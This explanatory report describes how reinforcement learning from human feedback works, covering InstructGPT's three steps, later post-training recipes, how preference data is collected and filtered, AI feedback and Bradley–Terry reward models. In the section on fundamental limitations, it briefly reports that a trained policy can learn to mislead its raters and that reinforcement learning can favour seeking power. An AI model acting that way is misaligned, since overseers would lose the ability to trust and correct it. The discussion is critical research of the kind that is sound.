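# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how the pipeline works, where it goes wrong, and whether it can train any behaviour

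## What RLHF is and what has been claimed for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. With a language model, a person usually reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons, train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built the modern form of the method in 2017 for simulated robots and video games. OpenAI began applying it to language models in 2019 and later used it to train ChatGPT, which made the method famous. RLHF is now one stage of post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

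### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text comes before it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied the name George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

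The base model had the right answer, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge. Questions on web pages often appear in lists, so a model that predicts web text well may follow one question with another. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described a similar case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). A user who asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because the model continues the request as if it were text on a random web page.

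A direct remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample prompts and developers train the model to imitate them. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format well, but imitation is a crude proxy for quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym. Imitation also pushes the model to reproduce the weak examples as well as the strong ones.

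Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, a number that rates each attempt, and adjusts the system to make high-reward attempts more frequent. The system being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The hard part is supplying the reward. A program can score a game of chess or a sum with a known result, but nobody has written a formula for a good summary or good advice. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, but critics have found that its scores match human judgement poorly.

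People can tell which of two summaries is better even if they can't write a formula for what makes a summary good. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, designed their method for tasks like this, where people can recognise the desired behaviour but can't demonstrate it. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. Raters compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A reward predictor learned from their choices while the policy trained against it. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

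Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of its prose, and labellers preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The models became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues then worked more closely with their labellers and collected about 64,000 comparisons of summaries. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate examples. Some of the gain, but not most of it, came from the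 summaries being longer.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

The pipeline that later work treats as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a set of models based on GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest.

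Contractors first wrote answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 training prompts. The resulting SFT model later served as both the starting point for the policy and the fixed reference model that the policy must not drift too far from.

OpenAI next trained a reward model, which can score answers that no person has read. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are pairs of answers with the better one labelled, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. OpenAI took a six-billion-parameter SFT model, replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score.

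In the last step, OpenAI trained the policy on about 31,000 further prompts without human labels, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and PPO shifted the policy's probabilities towards answers with high scores. A penalty kept the policy close to the reference model, because the reward model had learned from answers much like the reference model's and its scores for very different text are unreliable. The penalty grew with the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which measures how much more probable the policy makes its own answers than the reference model did, on average and on a logarithmic scale. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and about 6.9 nats (the natural logarithm of 1,000) when the policy always gives one particular answer that the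 reference model gave once in a thousand tries.

Other developers took up the method because of its results. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. On tasks such as summarisation, where everything in the answer should come from the source, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was somewhat less toxic than GPT-3 but no less biased. It also scored lower than GPT-3 on several public language tests, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They reversed much of the drop by mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training.

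The headline figures measure agreement with a small group of contractors, who supplied both the training comparisons and the main evaluations. A separate set of contractors who had produced no training data liked InstructGPT about as much, which counts against simple overfitting, though they came from the same vendors. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of its labellers, OpenAI's researchers and, to some extent, its customers, with no guarantee that it reflects those of any broader group. According to the same announcement, the training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

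### Preference training in the recipes of 2024 to 2026

Developers have since added stages around the original three and replaced some of them. One replacement is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Another is rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring ones.

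The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In RLVR, the reward comes from a program that checks each answer, not from human preferences. The program might compare a mathematical result with the known solution or test whether a text obeys a stated constraint, and the model receives a reward only if the answer passes.

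The table follows the outline in Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, with some detail from Lambert's book.

| Model | Developer and date | Stages in order |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI, March 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 2 | Meta, July 2023 | SFT, then several rounds of rejection sampling and PPO with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
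| Llama 3 | Meta, July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | Allen Institute for AI, November 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | SFT on reasoning examples, large-scale RLVR, rejection sampling and SFT, final reinforcement learning on verifiable and preference rewards |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi, January 2026 | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one |
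| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA, June 2026 | SFT, more than ten specialist models, distillation into one over two rounds |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft, June 2026 | Three specialist reinforcement learning runs, SFT on their outputs, a final reinforcement learning run |

Lambert and colleagues published scores after each stage of training Tülu 3, which show roughly what preference training contributed. The 405-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, was 30.4% after SFT, 49.8% after DPO (the preference-training stage) and 51.4% after RLVR. Most of the improvement in chat therefore came from preference training. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after RLVR. These results cover only one model and one ordering of the stages, but they fit Lambert's general description of preference training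 as mainly shaping style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

In the recipes of 2026, developers instead train a set of specialist models, for example in mathematics, coding and the use of software tools, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning. They then distil the specialists into a single general model. The general model writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialist in that subject. Lambert and Timbers attribute the change to two factors: abilities compete when developers train them all in one run, and separate teams can conveniently work on specialists in parallel. The practice is common but not universal, as the Microsoft recipe shows. Developers can use human preferences when they train a specialist or in a final stage of training, but the outlines rarely make clear how much of the reward comes from them.

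Far less is known about the closed laboratories. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, and their developers have not released the full details. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from anonymous models, had public post-training data. Outsiders therefore do not know how many human comparisons the leading models learn from, who makes those comparisons, what share of the judgements now comes from other AI models, or how developers weigh preferences against verifiable rewards. Detailed evidence about RLHF comes mostly from open models and from papers the laboratories chose to publish.

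### The claim that RLHF is a universal optimiser

Some teachers have drawn a very general lesson from this record. In October 2024 a lecturer at Carnegie Mellon University told students that RLHF applies whenever nobody can write down a perfect reward function but people can show the behaviour they want through preferences. The lecturer concluded that RLHF algorithms are "universal optimizers that operate over preferences and (therefore) implicitly specified reward ...". The supporting example was an experiment that used DPO to train language models to break off an unsafe answer and start again.

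There is a modest claim here and a bold one. It is nearly true by construction that developers can apply RLHF wherever they have comparisons, since the pipeline accepts labelled pairs on any subject. To call it a universal optimiser is to say that it will also deliver the behaviour people had in mind. For any given behaviour, that takes three things:

- Preferences can specify the behaviour. Some pattern of choices between pairs of answers must single it out from the alternatives.
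- Raters can judge it. The people making the choices must be able to tell better from worse in what they see, with the time and knowledge they have.
- Training can reach it. The algorithm must be able to move the policy from its starting model to the behaviour, and the behaviour must hold up outside the training prompts.

The robot's backflip met all three conditions. A flip is visible in a short clip, people without training can rank two attempts, and the simulated robot could learn it gradually by trial and error. The copied summaries of 2019 look like a failure of judgement, since labellers rewarded an easily checked sign of accuracy. OpenAI's remark about unlocking existing abilities raises a doubt about reach, because if preference training mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, its scope depends heavily on the base model.

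*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists 23 problems across the pipeline and classes 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental. Better methods could address a tractable problem within RLHF. Careless labelling is an example, since developers can pay for more time and more checks. Developers could overcome a fundamental problem only by switching to a method that no longer counts as RLHF. Good practice can reduce a fundamental problem, but developers have to cover the remainder with other safety measures or avoid RLHF for that purpose.

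Eight of the ten fundamental problems concern the human feedback or the reward model. A reward function may be unable to represent even one person's values, let alone those of people who disagree. Raters cannot evaluate very difficult work well, and a policy can learn to mislead them. The other two problems concern the policy. It may behave badly in new situations even if its training rewards were perfectly correct, and reinforcement learning can favour seeking power. By this count, the claim that RLHF can train any behaviour is weakest where people must specify and judge the behaviour, and a better optimiser would not fix that weakness.

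Casper and colleagues define RLHF as using a separate reward model, which excludes DPO, whereas the lecture counted DPO as RLHF. The difference matters little for problems that begin with the raters, because DPO learns from the same comparisons. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. They class a policy's weakness to deliberate attack as tractable, but grant that no one has yet achieved guaranteed robustness against realistic attacks. They also class the biases a policy inherits from its pretrained model as tractable, because developers can start from a better base model. That remedy is sensible, but it relies on pretraining to supply something that preference training did not.

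## Collecting human comparisons and checking their quality

To collect comparisons, a developer must choose prompts, generate answers to them, tell raters what counts as better, and decide what form their judgements should take. The best-documented examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert describes as the largest recent public releases of human preferences. The newest is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has 40,476 preference pairs judged by more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions.

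### Prompts, answers and instructions

The prompts determine which subjects a reward model learns about. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took over 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and drew equally from each. A language model then rated the prompts for complexity, and the most complex ones got double weight. They dropped prompts that contained code or were not in English, because their raters, about 1,000 people in the United States, could not judge them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* included both by hiring people with relevant degrees for science, software engineers for code and fluent speakers for 13 other languages.

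Ideally, the answers should be on-policy, meaning that the model in training, or a closely related one, wrote them. Because a reward model's scores are unreliable on unfamiliar text, developers need fresh comparisons as the policy's answers change. This limits the value of public data. For example, the answers in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models, so they are off-policy for almost anyone who downloads them.

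A preference label records only which of two answers the annotator judged better. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often still incorrect.

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues gave Scale AI, their data-labelling vendor, written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Later projects prepared raters more thoroughly. Ouyang and colleagues screened raters with a test, wrote instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. For the original HelpSteer (2023), raters took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and were allowed to search the web but not to use language models.

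### Rankings, ratings and ties

Raters can score each answer separately or say which of two they prefer. Most developers train on these preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both kinds of judgement for the same answers and found that they mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases, so direct comparison picks up differences that a five-point score misses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that people's preferences can change with the type of feedback requested, so the two formats can also conflict.

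Raters can mark a tie at the midpoint of a five-point comparison scale, but a scale with an even number of points forces them to choose. HelpSteer2-Preference offered three strengths of preference in each direction and an option for pairs in which neither answer was valid. It had no option for a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted raters to look for small differences instead of staying neutral. Even so, the raters' choices averaged about zero, in effect a tie, in 22% of the samples, and the team left those pairs out of training.

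Developers often reduce a rater's graded answer to a plain "better" or "worse" before training. Others give strong preferences more weight. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that these developers set the weights by hand, with no model of how people choose between "slightly better" and "better". Their method uses the data to learn where raters draw those lines. A buyer should therefore decide how training will use the grades before paying for them.

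### Contracts, and why the data stays private

Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with data delivered weekly. Buyer and vendor use the first weeks to settle what the instructions mean, and the buyer can expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a buyer whose model is not ready cannot simply postpone. Teams new to the work sometimes pay for comparisons of answers from a model they have little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

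Very little of this data becomes public. According to Lambert, vendors' standard contracts often prohibit the buyer from releasing it. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, also point to licensing restrictions and concerns about intellectual property. Companies that publish their model weights have disclosed little more than totals. Meta reported over a million comparisons for Llama 2, and for Llama 3 it reported 10 million samples for supervised fine-tuning and preferences combined. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developer had released both all its human preference data and its collection methods. The measurements that follow therefore come from a few published datasets, which may be better or worse than what the leading laboratories buy.

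### How often raters agree

Raters working from the same instructions disagree on roughly one comparison in four, whereas raters choosing at random would disagree on half. Ouyang and colleagues found that the InstructGPT raters who supplied training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time and the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time.

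With some assumptions, an agreement rate can be turned into an accuracy rate. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that each rater finds it with the same probability p, and that raters make their errors independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If they agree 73% of the time, p is (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 0.84. A majority of three is right when at least two of the three are right, which has probability

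p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93.

On these assumptions, paying for three labels instead of one cuts the error rate from 16% to 7%.

Stiennon and colleagues' data partly test this calculation. On pairs that enough raters had judged, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The calculation predicts about 78% if researchers make errors as often as raters do. The increase is evidence against a more pessimistic explanation, in which raters agree completely on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest. That would also produce 73% agreement, but extra raters would not have helped, because the majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess.

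The check cannot show that there is one right answer. Suppose that 84% of people prefer short answers, 16% prefer long ones, and nobody makes mistakes. Two random raters will still agree 73% of the time, and a majority of three will favour the short answer 93% of the time. The calculation would count the minority's taste as error, and extra raters would only record the majority's taste more reliably. Errors are also not always independent. The 2019 labellers who took copied sentences as a sign of accuracy could have agreed perfectly and still missed what the researchers wanted.

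The level of agreement between raters doesn't show whether they disagree because of mistakes or differences in taste, but asking the same rater twice can help. A rater who made a mistake will often choose differently the second time, while one with a settled taste will not. How training should handle lasting disagreement over values is a separate problem.

### What filtering hides

Published agreement figures often look much better than 73%, partly because developers calculate them after filtering. The HelpSteer papers use a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 before filtering. Three to five raters judged most pairs, and Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements closest to each other. They dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart.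 For example, judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which are still too far apart. These steps raised kappa to 0.843, and removing the near-ties raised it to 0.878.

Keeping the most similar judgements necessarily raises agreement, so the final figure depends on the filter as much as on the raters. Clearer guidance, the removal of unreliable raters and this kind of filtering raised agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 from 0.465 to 0.791. By the end, Wang and colleagues and their vendor had excluded about half of the annotations. Such filters remove careless work, but they also remove pairs on which careful people disagree.

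The choice of vendor may also affect the ratings. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters at Scale AI mostly called one answer "better", while those at a second vendor, Translated, gave more hedged judgements. Wang and colleagues suggest the vendors may have trained their raters differently, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

Estimates of label noise, the share of labels that are wrong, vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspect labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.8% in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which draws on online forums. The flagged labels are not necessarily wrong. Pan and colleagues work with labels on single answers, and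 a label that originally meant "better than the other answer" may look wrong when applied to one answer alone.

Djuhera and colleagues instead used an independent reward model to check the labels in five datasets. In four of them, its scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. One of the four was UltraFeedback, where Pan and colleagues had found only 6% of labels suspect. This gap suggests that a noise estimate depends heavily on the tool used to check the labels. The match was closer in the fifth dataset, which consisted of code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

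### Whether raters have a preference at all

All these estimates assume that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often don't have one. Survey researchers have known of the problem for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that looked almost random. Later experiments showed that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

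Ghafouri and colleagues divide rating responses into four kinds. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one rater had scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and they classified each case.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Share of the 44 cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | 57% | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
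| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and it shifts with context | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the task or was not paying attention | 9% | A reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
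| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The percentages cover only cases that were already inconsistent, not human feedback in general. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed every case involving a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude.

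The second test used PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On the reactor prompts, 24% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, compared with 5% on a pair about Goldman Sachs.

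Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency changes the final labels. They called raters inconsistent if their scores within a theme, such as self-harm, were widely spread compared with a random selection of their own scores. The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

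The headline figure appears to add together two separate results. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each of 150 prompts was harmful. Panels drawn only from the consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from general panels on 17 prompts (11%), and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half did so on 11 (7%). If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

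Even 11% may be too high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, on which verdicts flip easily. They aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven severity levels. The measure of inconsistency is also open to doubt, because prompts on one theme differ in severity. A careful rater who distinguishes between them can look inconsistent, while one who marks them all as harmful looks consistent. This could explain part of the 13-point gap.

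The repeated greetings and reworded prompts are better evidence, because their content was the same or nearly the same. They show that some responses carry no information about values. Both datasets use numerical scores, however, so they don't show how common such responses are in pairwise comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models. Their argument applies most strongly to judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where developers also have no program to check the answer.

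### What AI labels save, and what they pass on

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model. Anthropic introduced the term in its 2022 paper on constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles. A model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then judges which of two new answers better fits a principle, and developers train the reward model on those judgements. In the original work, AI supplied the comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supplied those for helpfulness. The method still relies on human judgement, but people exercise it mainly by writing a short list of principles rather than by labelling thousands of comparisons.

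The main attraction of AI labels is their price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a label costs $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a person, leaving out the cost of training raters, hiring experts and setting up the AI. In its experiments, adding AI labels to human ones did not help. The model trained on both won 46–48% of comparisons with a model trained on human labels alone, depending on whether the scoring corrected for length. Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, but expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually.

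Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias. AI judges tend to have low noise and high bias. In *FLASK* (2023), agreement between AI judges was 0.835 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.488 between people. This shows that the AI judges were more consistent, but not that they were more accurate. Taking the majority of several labels reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

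Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled some widely used datasets of 2023, favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. AI judges can also favour an answer because of its position in the pair. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude models of 2023. In HelpSteer2-Preference, people chose the second answer only 5 percentage points more often than the first, and even that gap may have arisen because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. Developers can reduce the effect of position by showing each pair in both orders. A judge's bias towards certain content is harder to cancel, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn that bias.

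In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared human, AI and combined labelling. They used each method to filter a pool of public preference pairs, trained reward models on the results and averaged the models' scores over several benchmarks. Filtering by AI alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the average 0.9 points above that of AI labelling alone.

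However, the people in this experiment had help. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, the gain was 0.4 points, less than the 0.6 points by which the sets of pairs differed before anyone labelled them. It rose to 1.1 points when raters also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants under a strict protocol. The advantage of human labelling therefore came mostly from giving people good tools while keeping them responsible for the final decision. The comparison covers one round of one project, and the stronger AI judges of 2026 might do better on their own. Liu and colleagues later used the combined method to produce a much larger set of 26 million curated pairs. Their best reward model scored higher than every other open model on seven benchmarks.

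### Checks for a buyer of preference data

A buyer can run most of the following checks during the first weeks of a contract, while there is still time to change the instructions.

- Label a sample in-house before the first delivery, and compare each rater's choices with it. Include some pairs in which one answer is plainly better, since a rater who misses those is careless or has misunderstood the task.
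- Ask for every individual judgement, including those the vendor discarded. Calculate agreement before and after filtering, and read some of the discarded pairs.
- Repeat some items without telling the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 repeats per rater. In their example this adds $250 to a $5,000 job.
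- Reverse the order of the answers in some of the repeats, to measure position bias.
- For questions of harm or values, write a second version of 10–15% of the items with the same meaning and different wording. Large shifts mean that the wording is producing part of the preference.
- Offer an "unsure" option, at least in a trial, and look at where raters use it.
- Interview a few raters about what they take "helpful" to mean. One may reward information and another emotional support, and both will pass every test of consistency.
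- Give the same pairs to each vendor, and repeat them in later batches, to find differences in how raters use the scale.
- Compare AI labels with human ones separately for each subject and type of answer, because a good average can hide a strong bias in one area.
- Train a reward model on each batch as it arrives and test it on the in-house sample. If the score stops improving, revise the instructions or the choice of prompts before the next delivery.

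## Training the reward model and testing it

The usual formula for turning preference pairs into scores comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength. If answer A has strength a and answer B has strength b, the chance that a rater prefers A is A's share of the total:

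P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b)

A neural network can output negative numbers, so developers write the strengths as exponentials, a = e^s and b = e^t, and have the network output the scores s and t. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, goes through the algebra. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^s gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − s)) = σ(s − t)

where σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

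*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula from the economics of choice. It assumes that a person perceives the quality of each answer with some random error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is again σ(s − t). The model therefore assumes that every answer carries the same amount of noise and that all answers to a prompt lie on one scale. Under the model, raters who prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time must prefer A to C 88% of the time, but real raters may not.

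Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its choices, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per pair. Reversing the sign gives a loss, a quantity that training reduces. If the rater chose A, the loss for that pair is

−ln σ(s − t) = ln(1 + e^(t − s))

If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, their strengths are e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^0.2 = 1.22. The predicted chance of the rater's choice is then 3.32 / 4.54, or 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.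 Choices to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, including labelling errors.

Some developers adjust this loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference when raters had a strong preference, so the model had to score those answers further apart. A margin of 1 would raise the loss in the example from 0.31 to 0.69. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale.

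### What the comparisons leave open

Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.2, so a score of zero has no special meaning. The constant added to the scores can differ between prompts, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a computer program that scores 1. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the score of one reference answer makes the scores unique.

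This affects rejection sampling, where Lambert warns that fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, instead of the best answer to each, can favour easy prompts. The constant does no harm in reinforcement learning, since it changes the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount.

The size of the gaps between scores does matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) points out that doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still produce different policies. In the Bradley–Terry model, the assumed noise fixes the scale, so a one-point gap always means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) shows that the scale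 is no longer fixed if the reward model also learns how noisy each answer's score is, because multiplying all the scores and noise levels by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The paper restores the scale by labelling some answers according to whether they pass a low threshold and a high one.

Comparisons also fail to specify a behaviour when they don't separate it from the features that usually accompany it. If the better answers in a dataset are usually longer, a model that rewards length may fit the choices as well as one that rewards quality. To distinguish the two, developers need pairs in which the longer answer is worse, not just more pairs of the same kind.

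### How a language model becomes a reward model

Most reward models are language models with the final layer replaced, as in InstructGPT. The model processes the prompt and answer together, and the new layer then computes a single number, the score, as a weighted sum of the model's internal state at the last token. The weights are learned. The same network scores both answers in a pair. If developers trained only the new layer, training would be logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' internal states, but they usually train the whole network.

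Developers traditionally train reward models on the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass sometimes helps. Eight of the 18 best reward models they trained had gone through the data twice. The starting model also mattered. On mathematics, reward models built on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat others built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. This suggests that much of a reward model's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones comes from its starting model.

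Lambert distinguishes these models from two kinds that developers use for reasoning, neither of which needs pairs of answers. An outcome reward model learns from answers marked right or wrong and gives a probability of success at each token. A process reward model learns from marks on individual reasoning steps.

### Written critiques and rubrics

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict, instead of only a score. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this or train one. According to Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, asking for the assessment first improves accuracy and gives developers something to inspect. The method is easy to set up and can draw on a strong model's knowledge, but writing an assessment takes more computing than producing one number. These models also struggle to judge answers to problems they could not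 solve themselves.

A rubric makes the standard explicit by listing the criteria, often written for one prompt, that an AI judge uses to mark an answer. If a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, the rubric might give five points for warning about bleeding, three for advising the user to ask a pharmacist and one for brevity. A long answer that does the first two earns 8/9, or 0.89. Developers can change the standard by editing the list, without paying for new comparisons.

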